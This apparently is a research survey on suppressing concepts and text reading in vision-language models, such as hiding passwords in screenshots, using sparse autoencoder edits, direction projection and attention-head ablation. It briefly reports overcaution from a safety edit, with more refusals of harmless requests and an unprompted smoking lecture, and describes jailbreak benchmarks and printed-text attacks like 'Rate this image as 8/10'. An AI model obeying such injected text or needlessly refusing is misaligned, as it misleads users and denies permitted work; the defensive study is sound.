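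*Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) reports that projecting a single direction out of an object's tokens removed the object from 39.3% of captions. The paper warns against judging removal by that rate alone, because a crude edit can make an object disappear just by disrupting its representation.

For someone who relies on the answer, describing the wrong object is worse than leaving the object out, because a user can recognize a refusal or a description that stops short, but a fluent description of a cat gives no sign that anything is missing. If an assistant describes a login page to a blind user and calls the password field a search box, the user will look for a search box that isn't there. An agent working from the same description might type a search query into the password field, or submit the form with an invented password until the site locks the account.

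The operator could add a notice to the answer whenever a suppressed feature was active. The user would then know not to trust the description fully, but would also learn that the image contains a secret. An operator who wants to hide even the existence of the password can't give that warning.

### What "10 to 15% steerable" measures

SAUCE depends on finding features that control what the model says about a concept. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues found that only a small share of features were steerable, but they tested this by turning features up, so the result may not hold for suppression.

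They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and recorded how it divided its probability among them for each image. Then they set one feature to a strength of 150 in every patch and recorded the probabilities again. The steerability of feature $f$ is the squared change, averaged over the images $I$ and added up over the words $v$:

$$S_f = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

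$S_f$ is close to 1 if the edit moves practically all the probability onto one new word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words. The researchers called a feature steerable when its score exceeded 0.10, meaning roughly that it concentrated the probability on fewer than ten words. Of 12,000 features sampled from the 49,152 at layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these, including the "dragon" feature, directed all the probability to one concept. A feature for "apache" spread its effect over several words related to helicopters.

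A similar proportion of CLIP's original neurons were steerable, but there are far fewer neurons than autoencoder features. A quarter of the neurons at that layer gave access to only about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 for a quarter of the features. The autoencoder therefore gives an operator many more concepts to work with, even though most of its features fail the test.

The 10 to 15% figure is not an estimate of how many concepts one can hide. A feature that fails the test could still be useful for suppression, because it may represent something the 5,000 words don't cover, it may work only in combination with other features, or a strength of 150 may push the model into a state that no real image produces. A feature that passes could also be useless, since setting "dragon" to zero hides a dragon only if no other feature carries enough information to recognise it.

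Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features in tests where CLIP relied on the wrong part of a picture. In one test, CLIP had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and hair colour misled it. Setting the features for blond hair to zero raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. In another, CLIP had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background misled it. Suppressing the background features raised accuracy on the worst-affected group only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

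When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% on other groups, the two figures rose to 86.7% and 36.6%. The backgrounds seem to have kept much of their influence, unless CLIP's mistakes had other causes that the edit couldn't affect. Joseph and colleagues suspect that, in later layers, concepts spread across a whole picture are harder to separate than local ones such as hair. If they are right, a password field would be one of the easier cases in that respect, although they tested nothing so small.

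### Editing the language backbone instead

*DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026) edits the language backbone instead of the vision encoder. It aims to stop models from complying with harmful requests, such as one for a convincing fake website, not to hide objects. A harmful request can arrive in the text, the picture or both, and an edit in the backbone acts after the two have been combined. A password that reaches the backbone by several routes might need the same approach.

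The researchers began with a dictionary of 15,661 concepts. For each concept, they retrieved 50 captioned images that matched it and 50 that didn't, ran them through the model, and took the difference between the two sets' average internal vectors as the concept's direction. These directions served as the starting point for a sparse autoencoder, so the researchers didn't have to name every feature by hand. A stronger model sorted the concepts into desirable and undesirable ones. While the model writes its answer, the edit sets features close to the undesirable group to zero and strengthens those close to the desirable group. It applies to five middle layers and the first 50 tokens of the answer.

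Luo and colleagues tested this on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of requests designed to get around a model's safety training. An automatic judge gave 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 0 for an unsafe one. They also measured accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions about images.

| Model | Safety, unedited | Safety with DACO | MMMU, unedited | MMMU with DACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
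| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.543 | 0.841 | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.203 | 0.803 | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.649 | 0.970 | 66.3% | 62.0% |

On MM-SafetyBench, another collection of harmful requests, all three models scored above 0.98 with the same judge. The edit made Qwen2.5-VL about 15% slower per token. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9% to 11%.

These are large improvements for a small loss of ability. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from suppression, because DACO also boosts desirable features, and Luo and colleagues found that a stronger boost makes answers safer. The boost can also change harmless answers. When asked to write a travel brochure for a beach from a picture that included cigarettes, the edited model lectured the user about smoking before writing it.

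Anyone adapting DACO to passwords would also have to extend the edit beyond the first 50 tokens. Whether an answer is harmful is often clear from its opening words, where the model agrees or declines, but a password can appear anywhere, such as in the last line of a long screen transcript.

### Counting the leaks

If the object were a secret, every mention of it would be a leak. SAUCE's success rate is 86.3% with LLaVA and 93.8% with Llama, so a service that described 10,000 images of the object a day would average 1,370 leaks a day with LLaVA and 620 with Llama. To average no more than one leak a day, it would need a success rate of at least 99.99%.

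How much the edit helps depends on how often the unedited LLaVA would have mentioned the secret, which Li and colleagues don't report. If it would have done so every time, SAUCE cuts the leaks to about a seventh of the original number; if only half the time, to a little over a quarter. Either reduction would be useful against accidental leaks into emails and logs.

In LLaVA, 13.7% of open descriptions and 8.5% of answers to direct questions still revealed the suppressed object. A user who tries both will uncover the object in at least 13.7% of the images, and in as many as 22.2% if the two methods succeed on entirely different images.

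Repetition makes things worse still. Imagine an agent that comes across the same secret on ten different screens. If each screen fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.863^{10} \approx 0.77$$

for LLaVA, and 0.47 for Llama. The failures may not be independent, of course. At the other extreme, the edit always works for some secrets and never for others. Ten screens are then no riskier than one, but 137 of every thousand secrets in LLaVA have no protection at all.

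All these figures count only naming, because Li and colleagues did not test transcription.

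## Can a model be stopped from reading the characters of a password?

An arbitrary string like Tulip-4471 has no feature of its own, so an operator who wants to stop the model from transcribing it has to weaken the model's ability to read any text on the screen. Researchers have removed most of one small model's ability to read, which moderately reduced its other abilities. They tested this on signs, labels and infographics, not on passwords.

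Targeting individual characters doesn't look promising either. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of text that contained a one-character passkey, and recorded which attention heads attended to that character most consistently. The digit 1 and the letter i shared four of their top five heads, and 9, g and q shared three. The heads seem to respond to shapes, so blocking one character would also affect others that look like it. Even a perfect block on digits would also hide prices, dates and phone numbers.

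### Removing the directions that carry text

Steinberg and Gal used their projection method to try to remove the ability to read text from five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the text directions at every layer of the backbone by comparing 315 photographs with copies in which software had painted over the text with plausible background. The photographs came from EgoTextVQA, a set of questions about text in first-person photographs. Principal component analysis ranks the directions by how much of the variation in these differences each one captures. At layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction accounts for 72.9% of the variation. To check that this reflects text and not traces of the painting, the researchers also painted over random areas without text. The first direction then accounted for 12.3%, and removing it lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 percentage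 points.

The edit applies to every token, both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes the answer. A single direction supplies only one number per token, which is hardly enough to encode the characters of a word. More plausibly, the first direction signals that text is present or helps later layers find it, so the edit may disrupt reading without erasing the characters.

Steinberg and Gal learned the directions only from EgoTextVQA, then tested them on that collection and two others. OCRBench contains regular, irregular and artistic text, and InfoVQA asks about infographics. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the layer where it occurred. For the two models in the middle rows, the last column is the unedited accuracy minus the drop. For InternVL, the last column is inferred from the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%.

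| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA | Accuracy left on EgoTextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 22.0 (layer 4) | about 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 72.0 (layer 26) | about 25% |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 18.0 (layer 10) | about 29% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 29.0 (layer 17) | under 25% |

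In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, removing five directions at the most sensitive layer lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that its wider vectors store text more redundantly. If so, single-layer edits may work less well in bigger models, though this comparison covers only two sizes.

The table overstates what an operator could achieve, because it uses the best layer for each collection. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the best layer was 18 for photographs, 30 for OCRBench and 4 for infographics. An operator would have to choose an edit before knowing what the next image contains. Login pages also resemble infographics more than street signs, and this model lost only 22 points on infographics. Steinberg and Gal consider the method less reliable for dense documents, since painting over the text tends to damage the layout too.

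Their scoring also makes it hard to apply the results to passwords. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text or the expected text contained it. If the expected text were "Tulip-4471", "Tulip" would count as correct, but "Tulip-4477" would not, even though nine of its ten characters are right. A low score can therefore hide serious partial leaks.

However, some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses. A model can infer what a red octagonal sign says from its shape and color, but a random string offers no such clues. The edit might well hide random passwords better than these averages suggest, but it might hide passwords made of common words less well.

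### What the model loses along with reading

Steinberg and Gal tested three other abilities: counting objects, reasoning about where things are, and answering general questions about real-world photographs. The results differ greatly between Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B.

| Edit | Reading accuracy lost | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-4B**, unedited | – | 91.4% | 81.5% | 75.0% |
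| Layers 17–19, five directions | 56.2 points | 95.7% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Layers 16–20, three directions | 76.3 points | 98.3% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| Layers 16–20, one direction | 86.1 points | 89.7% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| **InternVL3.5-4B**, unedited | – | 78.9% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| Layer 2, one direction | 68.0 points | 69.2% | 25.0% | 42.0% |
| Layer 2, five directions | 54.6 points | 29.2% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
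| Layers 19–22, five directions | 73.2 points | 78.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |

Removing one direction from layers 16 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B suppresses reading the most. It reduces reading accuracy to at most 14% and lowers the score on general questions by 10 points. Removing three directions from the same layers suppresses reading less, so an operator can't assume that a harsher edit hides more.

Several edits improved counting. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the model's vectors, and that removing it frees some of that space. The improvement might be real, but their paper gives two different counting results for some edits, so gains of a few points are weak evidence. For five directions at layer 19, one table implies a gain of 4.8 points and another lists 0.2.

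The same kind of edit reduced performance more in the other models. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on general questions fell from 72% to 58%. Phi-4's scores fell by about 13 points on both spatial reasoning and general questions. In InternVL, editing layer 2 nearly destroyed spatial reasoning. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to InternVL's design. All image information enters at the first layer of the backbone, and they think reading and seeing are still closely intertwined one or two layers later.

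The last row of the table complicates that explanation. Removing five directions from layers 19 to 22 of InternVL lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, about as much as the edits to early layers did, and hardly affected anything else. Steinberg and Gal list this edit as a control. If the figure is right, editing late enough layers can remove most of InternVL's reading ability and leave its other visual abilities largely intact.

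All three of these tests involve images, but the edit also changes the vectors for the words in the user's prompt. It could therefore interfere with text-only tasks, such as copying a sentence from an email. Steinberg and Gal did not test this, but research on attention heads suggests the risk is real.

### Switching off the heads that read

Attention heads retrieve the characters from the image tokens, so they are another possible target. Steinberg and Gal ranked the 720 heads they counted in Qwen3-VL-4B by how strongly each attended to text relative to the background, and ablated the 93 that favoured text. This lowered reading accuracy by only 8.2 points, while ablating 93 random heads lowered it by 2.1 points.

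The ranking may explain why the effect was so small. Even the most selective head had a ratio of 1.41, and a head that attends to text doesn't necessarily pass on what it says. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* ranks heads by their output instead. The researchers placed random English words on photographs, took each head's output just before the model transcribed the word, and measured how strongly that output by itself favoured the right word. They then replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with its average over many images. This stopped all four tested models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, from transcribing the words. Ablating the same number of random late-layer heads had a smaller effect.

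Ablating the heads had modest side effects in Qwen3-VL-2B, where the researchers measured them. The model answered yes/no and number questions about images as well as before. On other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, it did slightly worse than when the researchers ablated random heads instead.

This is the most complete suppression of reading in any of these experiments, but the test was easy to pass. Each image held one common word in large type, and the model needed to write only one token, while a password usually takes several. The researchers used photographs as backgrounds because the unedited Qwen3-VL models, with the same prompt, read only 5 to 7% of the words on plain white, which is the background of many login forms.

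The closest thing to a password in this research is the passkey that Baek and colleagues used to find attention heads. They hid a sentence of the form "the passkey is [number]" in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images and asked the model for the number. A head scored a point when it attended most to a patch showing the number while the model was writing part of it. They did not repeat this test with the heads masked, but they did measure the effect of masking on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. Masking the top 20 heads lowered the score of Qwen2-VL-7B from 76.3 to 59.7 and that of InternVL2-8B from 39.1 to 24.2, so both models could evidently still read a good deal.

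### How much reading shares with copying

Language models have attention heads, known as retrieval heads, that copy words from the prompt into the answer. If the model also uses these heads to read text in images, switching them off will make it worse at handling plain text.

Baek and colleagues concluded that the two groups of heads are distinct. The groups' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. Huangfu and colleagues later found a large overlap in Qwen2-VL-2B, where 13 of the top 20 heads for transcribing images were also among the top 20 for copying plain text. The number was 17 for tables and 15 for formulas.

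The results are less contradictory than they sound. Two groups of 20 heads with a Jaccard similarity of 0.347 share about 10 heads, which many people would call a large overlap. Two groups that share 13 heads have a similarity of 0.48. The remaining difference could come from the models or from the tasks, since finding one number in a long text differs from transcribing a whole passage.

Ablating a model's reading heads can impair its handling of plain text, and the damage depends heavily on the model and on which heads the operator picks. When Baek and colleagues masked the 20 reading heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, its score on questions about plain text fell only from 58.0 to 56.8. Huangfu and colleagues ablated the top 20 heads for reading text in Qwen2-VL-2B, then asked the model to retrieve a sentence from a long plain-text prompt. The share of the sentence's words that it recovered fell from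 91% to 36%. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating 27 heads for reading running text left this share at 97%, but ablating 27 heads for reading tables lowered it to 41%.

Huangfu and colleagues also ablated the copying heads and tested how well the models could still transcribe text in images. They measured error as the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.62. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it rose from 0.012 to only 0.166, or about one correction for every six characters.

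For a ten-character password, that would leave eight or nine correct characters on average. If errors struck each character independently, the whole password would come through correctly with a probability of

$$(1 - 0.166)^{10} \approx 0.16 .$$

Real errors tend to cluster, so the model might read some passwords correctly and turn others into gibberish. The calculation also assumes that the model reads passwords as accurately as ordinary text. This overestimates its accuracy, because it can't use its knowledge of language to correct a misread digit.

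Other components also appear to carry some of the same information as the heads. In the character-swapping experiment by Huangfu and colleagues, the original character still scored higher than the one they swapped in.

Huangfu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B for text recognition and found that, for each task, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads remained in the top 20. An operator who fine-tunes a model may not have to search for the heads from scratch, though the importance of individual heads did change.

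### Hiding text from CLIP

Other researchers have tried to remove text earlier, in the vision encoder, usually to stop printed words from misleading CLIP. CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone has written "Goose" on it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP by switching off the attention heads that carry text into its summary token. This token is an extra vector, processed alongside the patches, that collects information from them to represent the whole image.

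To find the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention to the image patches went to the text. They then went down the ranking, switching off one head at a time and keeping it off if that improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. This procedure selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five CLIP models and 29 of 288 in the next larger one, the highest share among the five.

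Switching off these heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 percentage points, while lowering accuracy on clean ones by less than one point. On photographs of objects with real handwritten notes attached, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

CLIP can still read after *Dyslexify* makes it more resistant to misleading words. Hufe and colleagues tested this separately by showing CLIP pictures of words and having it choose the right word from a list. *Dyslexify* lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. With a short list, the largest model still chose correctly 54% of the time. The summary token therefore kept a lot of information about the text, even though it is the only part of the model that *Dyslexify* edits directly.

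*Dyslexify* would give a vision-language model like LLaVA-1.5 almost no protection. LLaVA-1.5 passes the 576 patch vectors to the backbone, and *Dyslexify* leaves the heads' contributions to those vectors in place. The edit can affect the vectors only indirectly, when patches in later layers take in information from the altered summary token. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that text can still reach models such as LLaVA through the patches.

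The text-suppression experiment in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* has a similar gap, because it didn't test transcription or include a language backbone. The researchers compared the strength of each autoencoder feature on ImageNet photographs with and without added words. They zeroed the features that the words made much stronger, along with any that pointed in a similar direction, for a total of 495 out of 49,152. Qin and colleagues edited only one or two features to hide a concept. On the three test collections, all of objects with misleading words, CLIP's accuracy rose from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%, so the words had less influence on which label it chose. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points.

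Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, adapted the idea to vision-language models. They point out that many of these models have no summary token to protect and rely on all the patch tokens, so they set the output of the encoder's text-reading heads to zero for every patch. This is the right place to edit for a model like LLaVA. Several models did substantially better on RIO-Bench, which tests whether models can answer questions about images despite misleading text. However, the result is only indirect evidence about transcription, because a model can ignore the word "Goose" when asked about the animal and still write it out on request.

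### Several routes to the backbone

Qwen3-VL takes image vectors from several depths of its encoder, so an operator would have to remove the text from all of them. According to Steinberg and Gal, these vectors come from blocks 8, 16 and 24 and enter the backbone at layers 0, 1 and 2. The operator can't assume the same edit will work for all three, because a direction that carries text at one depth may represent something else at another.

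An edit in the middle of the backbone avoids this problem because the routes have merged by then. This fits Steinberg and Gal's results for Qwen3-VL-4B, which showed a small peak in sensitivity at layer 2, where the last vectors arrive, and a much larger one at layers 16 to 20. However, there isn't always a single place to edit. Qwen3-VL-2B is sensitive at layers 8 to 15 and again at layers 25 and 26, close to its output.

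Printed text can also affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't transcribe it. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, six models rated street photographs from 0 to 10. Each photograph had a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" printed on it. All six shifted their ratings towards the printed number. When asked for a rating without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the printed number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

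The influence of these numbers was spread over many directions. The first accounted for less than 25% of the variance, whereas Steinberg and Gal's first direction for reading accounted for 72.9%. Removing a few directions might therefore prevent a model from writing out a password but still let it confirm a guess or act on the password's content. This is speculative, since neither paper tested whether removing the reading directions also removes the influence.

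### The price of a model that can't read

People give a model screenshots and documents largely because it can read them. The edit that cut Qwen3-VL-4B's reading accuracy by 86 points would make it close to useless for filling in a form or summarizing an invoice. A weaker edit can leave a model that still answers one text question in five, which is too unreliable for office work but too accurate for the model to be trusted with secrets.

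Blocking all text makes more sense when the task doesn't involve reading, such as counting stock on a shelf, steering a robot around furniture or describing holiday photographs. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited CLIP models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it. For such tasks, blocking text gives some protection to a password on a sticky note in the background, with little loss of usefulness.

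The operator could also apply the edit only when necessary. In their later work on CLIP, Liu and colleagues added a gate to each text-reading head that suppresses the head only when its output is well above its normal level on images without text. This keeps the edit from damaging images that contain no text. The gate doesn't help with a login page, where "Username", "Help" and the page title can trigger suppression just as the password can.

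A more precise option would be to apply the edit only to the image tokens that show the password. In experiments by Huangfu and colleagues, replacing what the reading heads fetched from unrelated patches, rather than from the character's own, had almost no effect on the next character (0.004 logits). Removing the content of a few tokens might therefore stop these heads from copying the password while the rest of the page stays readable. But the operator would first have to find the password on the screen, and anyone who can do that can also black it out before the model receives the image.

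## Why does suppression miss cases or damage other abilities?

Zeroing a feature hides a concept only if the feature is active whenever the concept is in the image, and if nothing else in the vector reveals the concept. Both conditions often fail even without an attack. Zeroing the feature may also remove information that the model needs for other tasks. Most of the measurements below come from images of ordinary objects, some come from chest X-rays, one comes from spelling in language models, and none involve passwords.

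### One concept, several features

A small autoencoder might have a single feature for password fields. A larger one may replace it with several features that are active on different images. This is called feature splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model of it. The original feature has direction $d$ and strength $z$. Each new feature $i$ has the same direction, but its strength is $z$ on its own set of inputs $A_i$ and zero elsewhere. The sets cover all inputs without overlapping, so the new features together contribute exactly what the original did.

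Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one new feature covers the 60% of passwords that appear on white login pages, and others cover dark login pages and terminal windows. An operator who zeroes only the first feature leaves the other 40% of passwords unsuppressed. If the test images are all white login pages, the edit will appear to work every time.

Absorption is harder to notice. Take a "password field" feature with direction $w_1$ and a "bank login page" feature with direction $w_2$, perpendicular to it. Every bank login page has a password field, so its vector is $w_1 + w_2$. An autoencoder can represent this with two active features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use one merged feature:

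$$w_1 + w_2 = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The merged feature rebuilds the vector just as well with a strength of only 1.41. Training penalizes total strength, so it favours the merged version, as Shi and colleagues explain in their review. The "password field" feature then does not activate on bank pages, so zeroing it there has no effect. Zeroing the merged feature would hide both the password field and the fact that the page belongs to a bank.

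The measured cases of absorption come from language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that can fail to activate on the word "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. In such spelling tests, Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising as the autoencoder gets wider and sparser. The rate for images could be quite different. An operator can look for absorption by training a linear classifier for the concept on the original vectors. An image is suspicious if the classifier responds strongly but the concept's feature doesn't, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the classifier.

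An autoencoder can also split a visual concept across features that cover different parts of an object. A standard autoencoder processes each patch separately, and shuffling the patches wouldn't change its training loss, so the loss doesn't reward it for using the same feature on neighbouring parts of an object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found features whose activations had gaps inside the objects they were supposed to cover. They used DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, and photographs with hand-labelled regions. For each type of object or surface, they picked the single feature that detected it best. These features scored 57.5% as high as a linear classifier that read the full vectors, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

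Missing a patch matters more for a password than for a sofa. If a password covers three patches and the feature doesn't activate on one of them, a third of the password is left unedited.

### Features with more than one job

When several concepts share a feature, editing it to suppress one damages the others. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in RadVLM, a model built on Qwen3-VL-8B that writes chest X-ray reports. They zeroed 500 features one at a time at layer 16 of the language backbone, had the model write reports on 100 X-rays, and used a scoring model to count the errors.

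Of the 500 features, 100 reduced false findings when zeroed, and 80 of those 100 also increased missed findings. The researchers take this as a sign that a single feature can help with one kind of error and hurt with another. But 397 of all 500 features increased missed findings when zeroed, which is almost the same proportion, so the features behind false findings don't seem unusually likely to also help the model avoid missed ones. These counts include changes of any size, so some may be noise.

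The final method suppresses some features and boosts others. On 3,314 test X-rays, it reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false findings. The main quality score still rose from 27.7% to 28.8%, because recovering a real finding raises the score more than adding a false one lowers it. An operator who checked only that score would have missed the increase in false findings.

### Features chosen on the wrong images

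SAUCE's autoencoder failed when moved to a model with a different vision encoder. An autoencoder can also fail with the same encoder when the images change.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, then trained one classifier on DINOv2's original vectors and another on the autoencoder's features. The features did slightly better than the original vectors on new photographs and pencil sketches. On paintings, cartoons and sculptures, accuracy was 75.15% with the original vectors and 66.31% with the features. The drop with CLIP was smaller, from 57.54% to 55.77%. These experiments test recognition, not suppression, but a feature that no longer helps to recognise an object in a cartoon is a poor choice for suppressing it there. SAUCE's autoencoder also learned from ImageNet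 photographs, and screenshots look less like those than many paintings do.

An edit can also do harm when the images differ from those the autoencoder was trained on. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) developed VS2, which edits CLIP's summary vector to improve classification. It strengthens all the active features by the same factor, which pushes the vector away from that of an average image. VS2 improved accuracy on all nine image collections they tried when the autoencoder was trained on similar images. On photographs of aircraft, an autoencoder trained on aircraft raised accuracy from 24.87% to 27.69%, but one trained on a mixture of everyday objects and birds lowered it to 18.57%.

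Adding some examples of the right kind may not be enough. The mixture included bird photographs from the same collection as the bird test, yet accuracy on birds fell by 2.95 percentage points. The autoencoder rebuilt these vectors very badly. A standard measure is the unexplained share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU}(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\mu$ the average vector. A value above 1 means that guessing the average would have been better. For birds it was about 1.93, compared with 0.21 for one of the collections of everyday objects.

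Chatzoudis and colleagues use this measure as a safeguard, so VS2 leaves an image's vector unchanged if the error for that image is too high. At most settings, this check blocked the edit on nearly every aircraft photograph, and accuracy returned to 24.87%. Skipping the edit is safe for classification but dangerous for a password filter, because an unedited screenshot still shows the password. The operator would have to reject the image instead, and would then reject most screenshots of a kind that the autoencoder had not learned.

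### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

Passing on the rebuilt vector, as SAUCE does, discards everything the autoencoder missed, which can greatly reduce accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's summary vector with the rebuilt one, without changing any features, accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 56.64% to 36.33%.

VS2 in effect adds the missing part back, and accuracy on the same photographs rose to 58.14%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found a similar problem with X-ray reports. Mixing in the rebuilt vector at a weight of 0.25 or more made the reports much worse, so they kept the original vector and added only the change caused by the edit. The damage isn't always so severe. LLaVA-1.5 still recognises most other objects with SAUCE.

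Adding the error back can expose a secret, depending on what the error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) models the error as three parts: features the autoencoder hasn't learned, information that doesn't break down into a few active features, and distortion the autoencoder introduces. Adding the error back cancels the distortion, which explains the better accuracy, but it also restores the other two parts.

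The characters of a password could well be in that restored part, because a string like Tulip-4471 has no feature of its own and is a small, local detail. Mencattini and colleagues offer indirect evidence that autoencoders can lose such detail. They built an autoencoder that encourages neighbouring patches to share features, which made the features easier to interpret but the rebuilt vectors less accurate. The share of variance explained fell by 0.37 for information that changes sharply from patch to patch, but by only 0.11 for information that changes slowly. If text behaves like other fine detail, making object features easier to interpret could leave more of a password in the restored part.

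### Rebuilding the vector is not the task

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct vectors, so most of its features represent whatever makes up a large part of those vectors, which may not be what a task depends on. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this a gap between what matters for reconstruction and what matters for the task.

To estimate its size, they compared VS2 with a version that selects features. For each test image, this version finds the 50 most similar training images and separates those with the most common label from the rest. It then strengthens the features that are more active in the first group and weakens the others. With true labels for the similar images, this version raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things, by 21.44 percentage points, compared with 4.12 for ordinary VS2.

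Most of that improvement probably comes from the labels. When the researchers used the same labels to edit CLIP's vector directly, with no autoencoder, the gain was 20.16 points. The experiment shows that labels help a lot, but it is weak evidence of how many useful features the autoencoder contains. A password is an extreme case of the mismatch. It contributes little to the vector of a whole screenshot, so the autoencoder can ignore it with little error, although it is the only part of the image that the operator cares about.

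### Training the autoencoder again

Two autoencoders trained with the same encoder, images and settings learn different features if their training starts from different random seeds. An operator who has validated an edit on one may want to use the corresponding edit on the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Karl Li, 2026) tested whether this works.

He trained five autoencoders for each of several setups and paired each sampled feature with the one in another autoencoder that matched it best by direction. He zeroed each feature separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ for the first feature and $\delta'$ for its match:

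$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

The sums run over all test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Encoder and layer edited | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
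| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

SigLIP, like CLIP, is an encoder trained on images and captions. Li developed the test on the third setup, so that setup's result is less independent than the others. When he paired features with those of an autoencoder with random directions, no pairs passed the test, so the matches are far better than chance.

Features with similar directions did not always have similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the first feature with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passing pairs at that layer rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

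The second autoencoder might hide a concept just as well using different features. Li measured changes in the encoder's output, not in a model's answers, and could not match more than nine in ten of the sampled features to a labelled object. But an operator who retrains an autoencoder should choose the features again and repeat the tests.

### Too weak or too strong

Subtracting more than the estimated strength of a concept can make up for an autoencoder that underestimates it, but no single multiplier is right for every image if the size of the error varies. SAUCE's multiplier of −0.5 amounts to subtracting one and a half times the estimate. Suppose the true strength of "password field" is 3 in each of three images. If the autoencoder estimates 2, SAUCE subtracts 3 and removes the concept exactly. If it estimates 1, SAUCE subtracts 1.5 and half of the concept remains. If it correctly estimates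 3, SAUCE subtracts 4.5 and leaves −1.5, which the model may read as something else entirely.

Stronger edits eventually damage the whole answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got the best X-ray reports when they applied 20% to 50% of the calculated change, depending on the model, and larger changes made the reports incoherent. Sparse CLIP's steering produced abnormally long answers at high strengths, and one edit to InternVL nearly destroyed its spatial reasoning.

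A quick test at the edited layer can lead researchers to choose an edit that is too weak. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) tried to remove 20 kinds of object, such as birds and horses, from the output of SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. He trained a linear classifier to recognise the object in the model's internal vectors and chose the weakest edit that left at most 5% of the object's patches recognisable. The object still appeared in about 32% of the finished images. Baker points out that later parts of the model and the text prompt can restore it.

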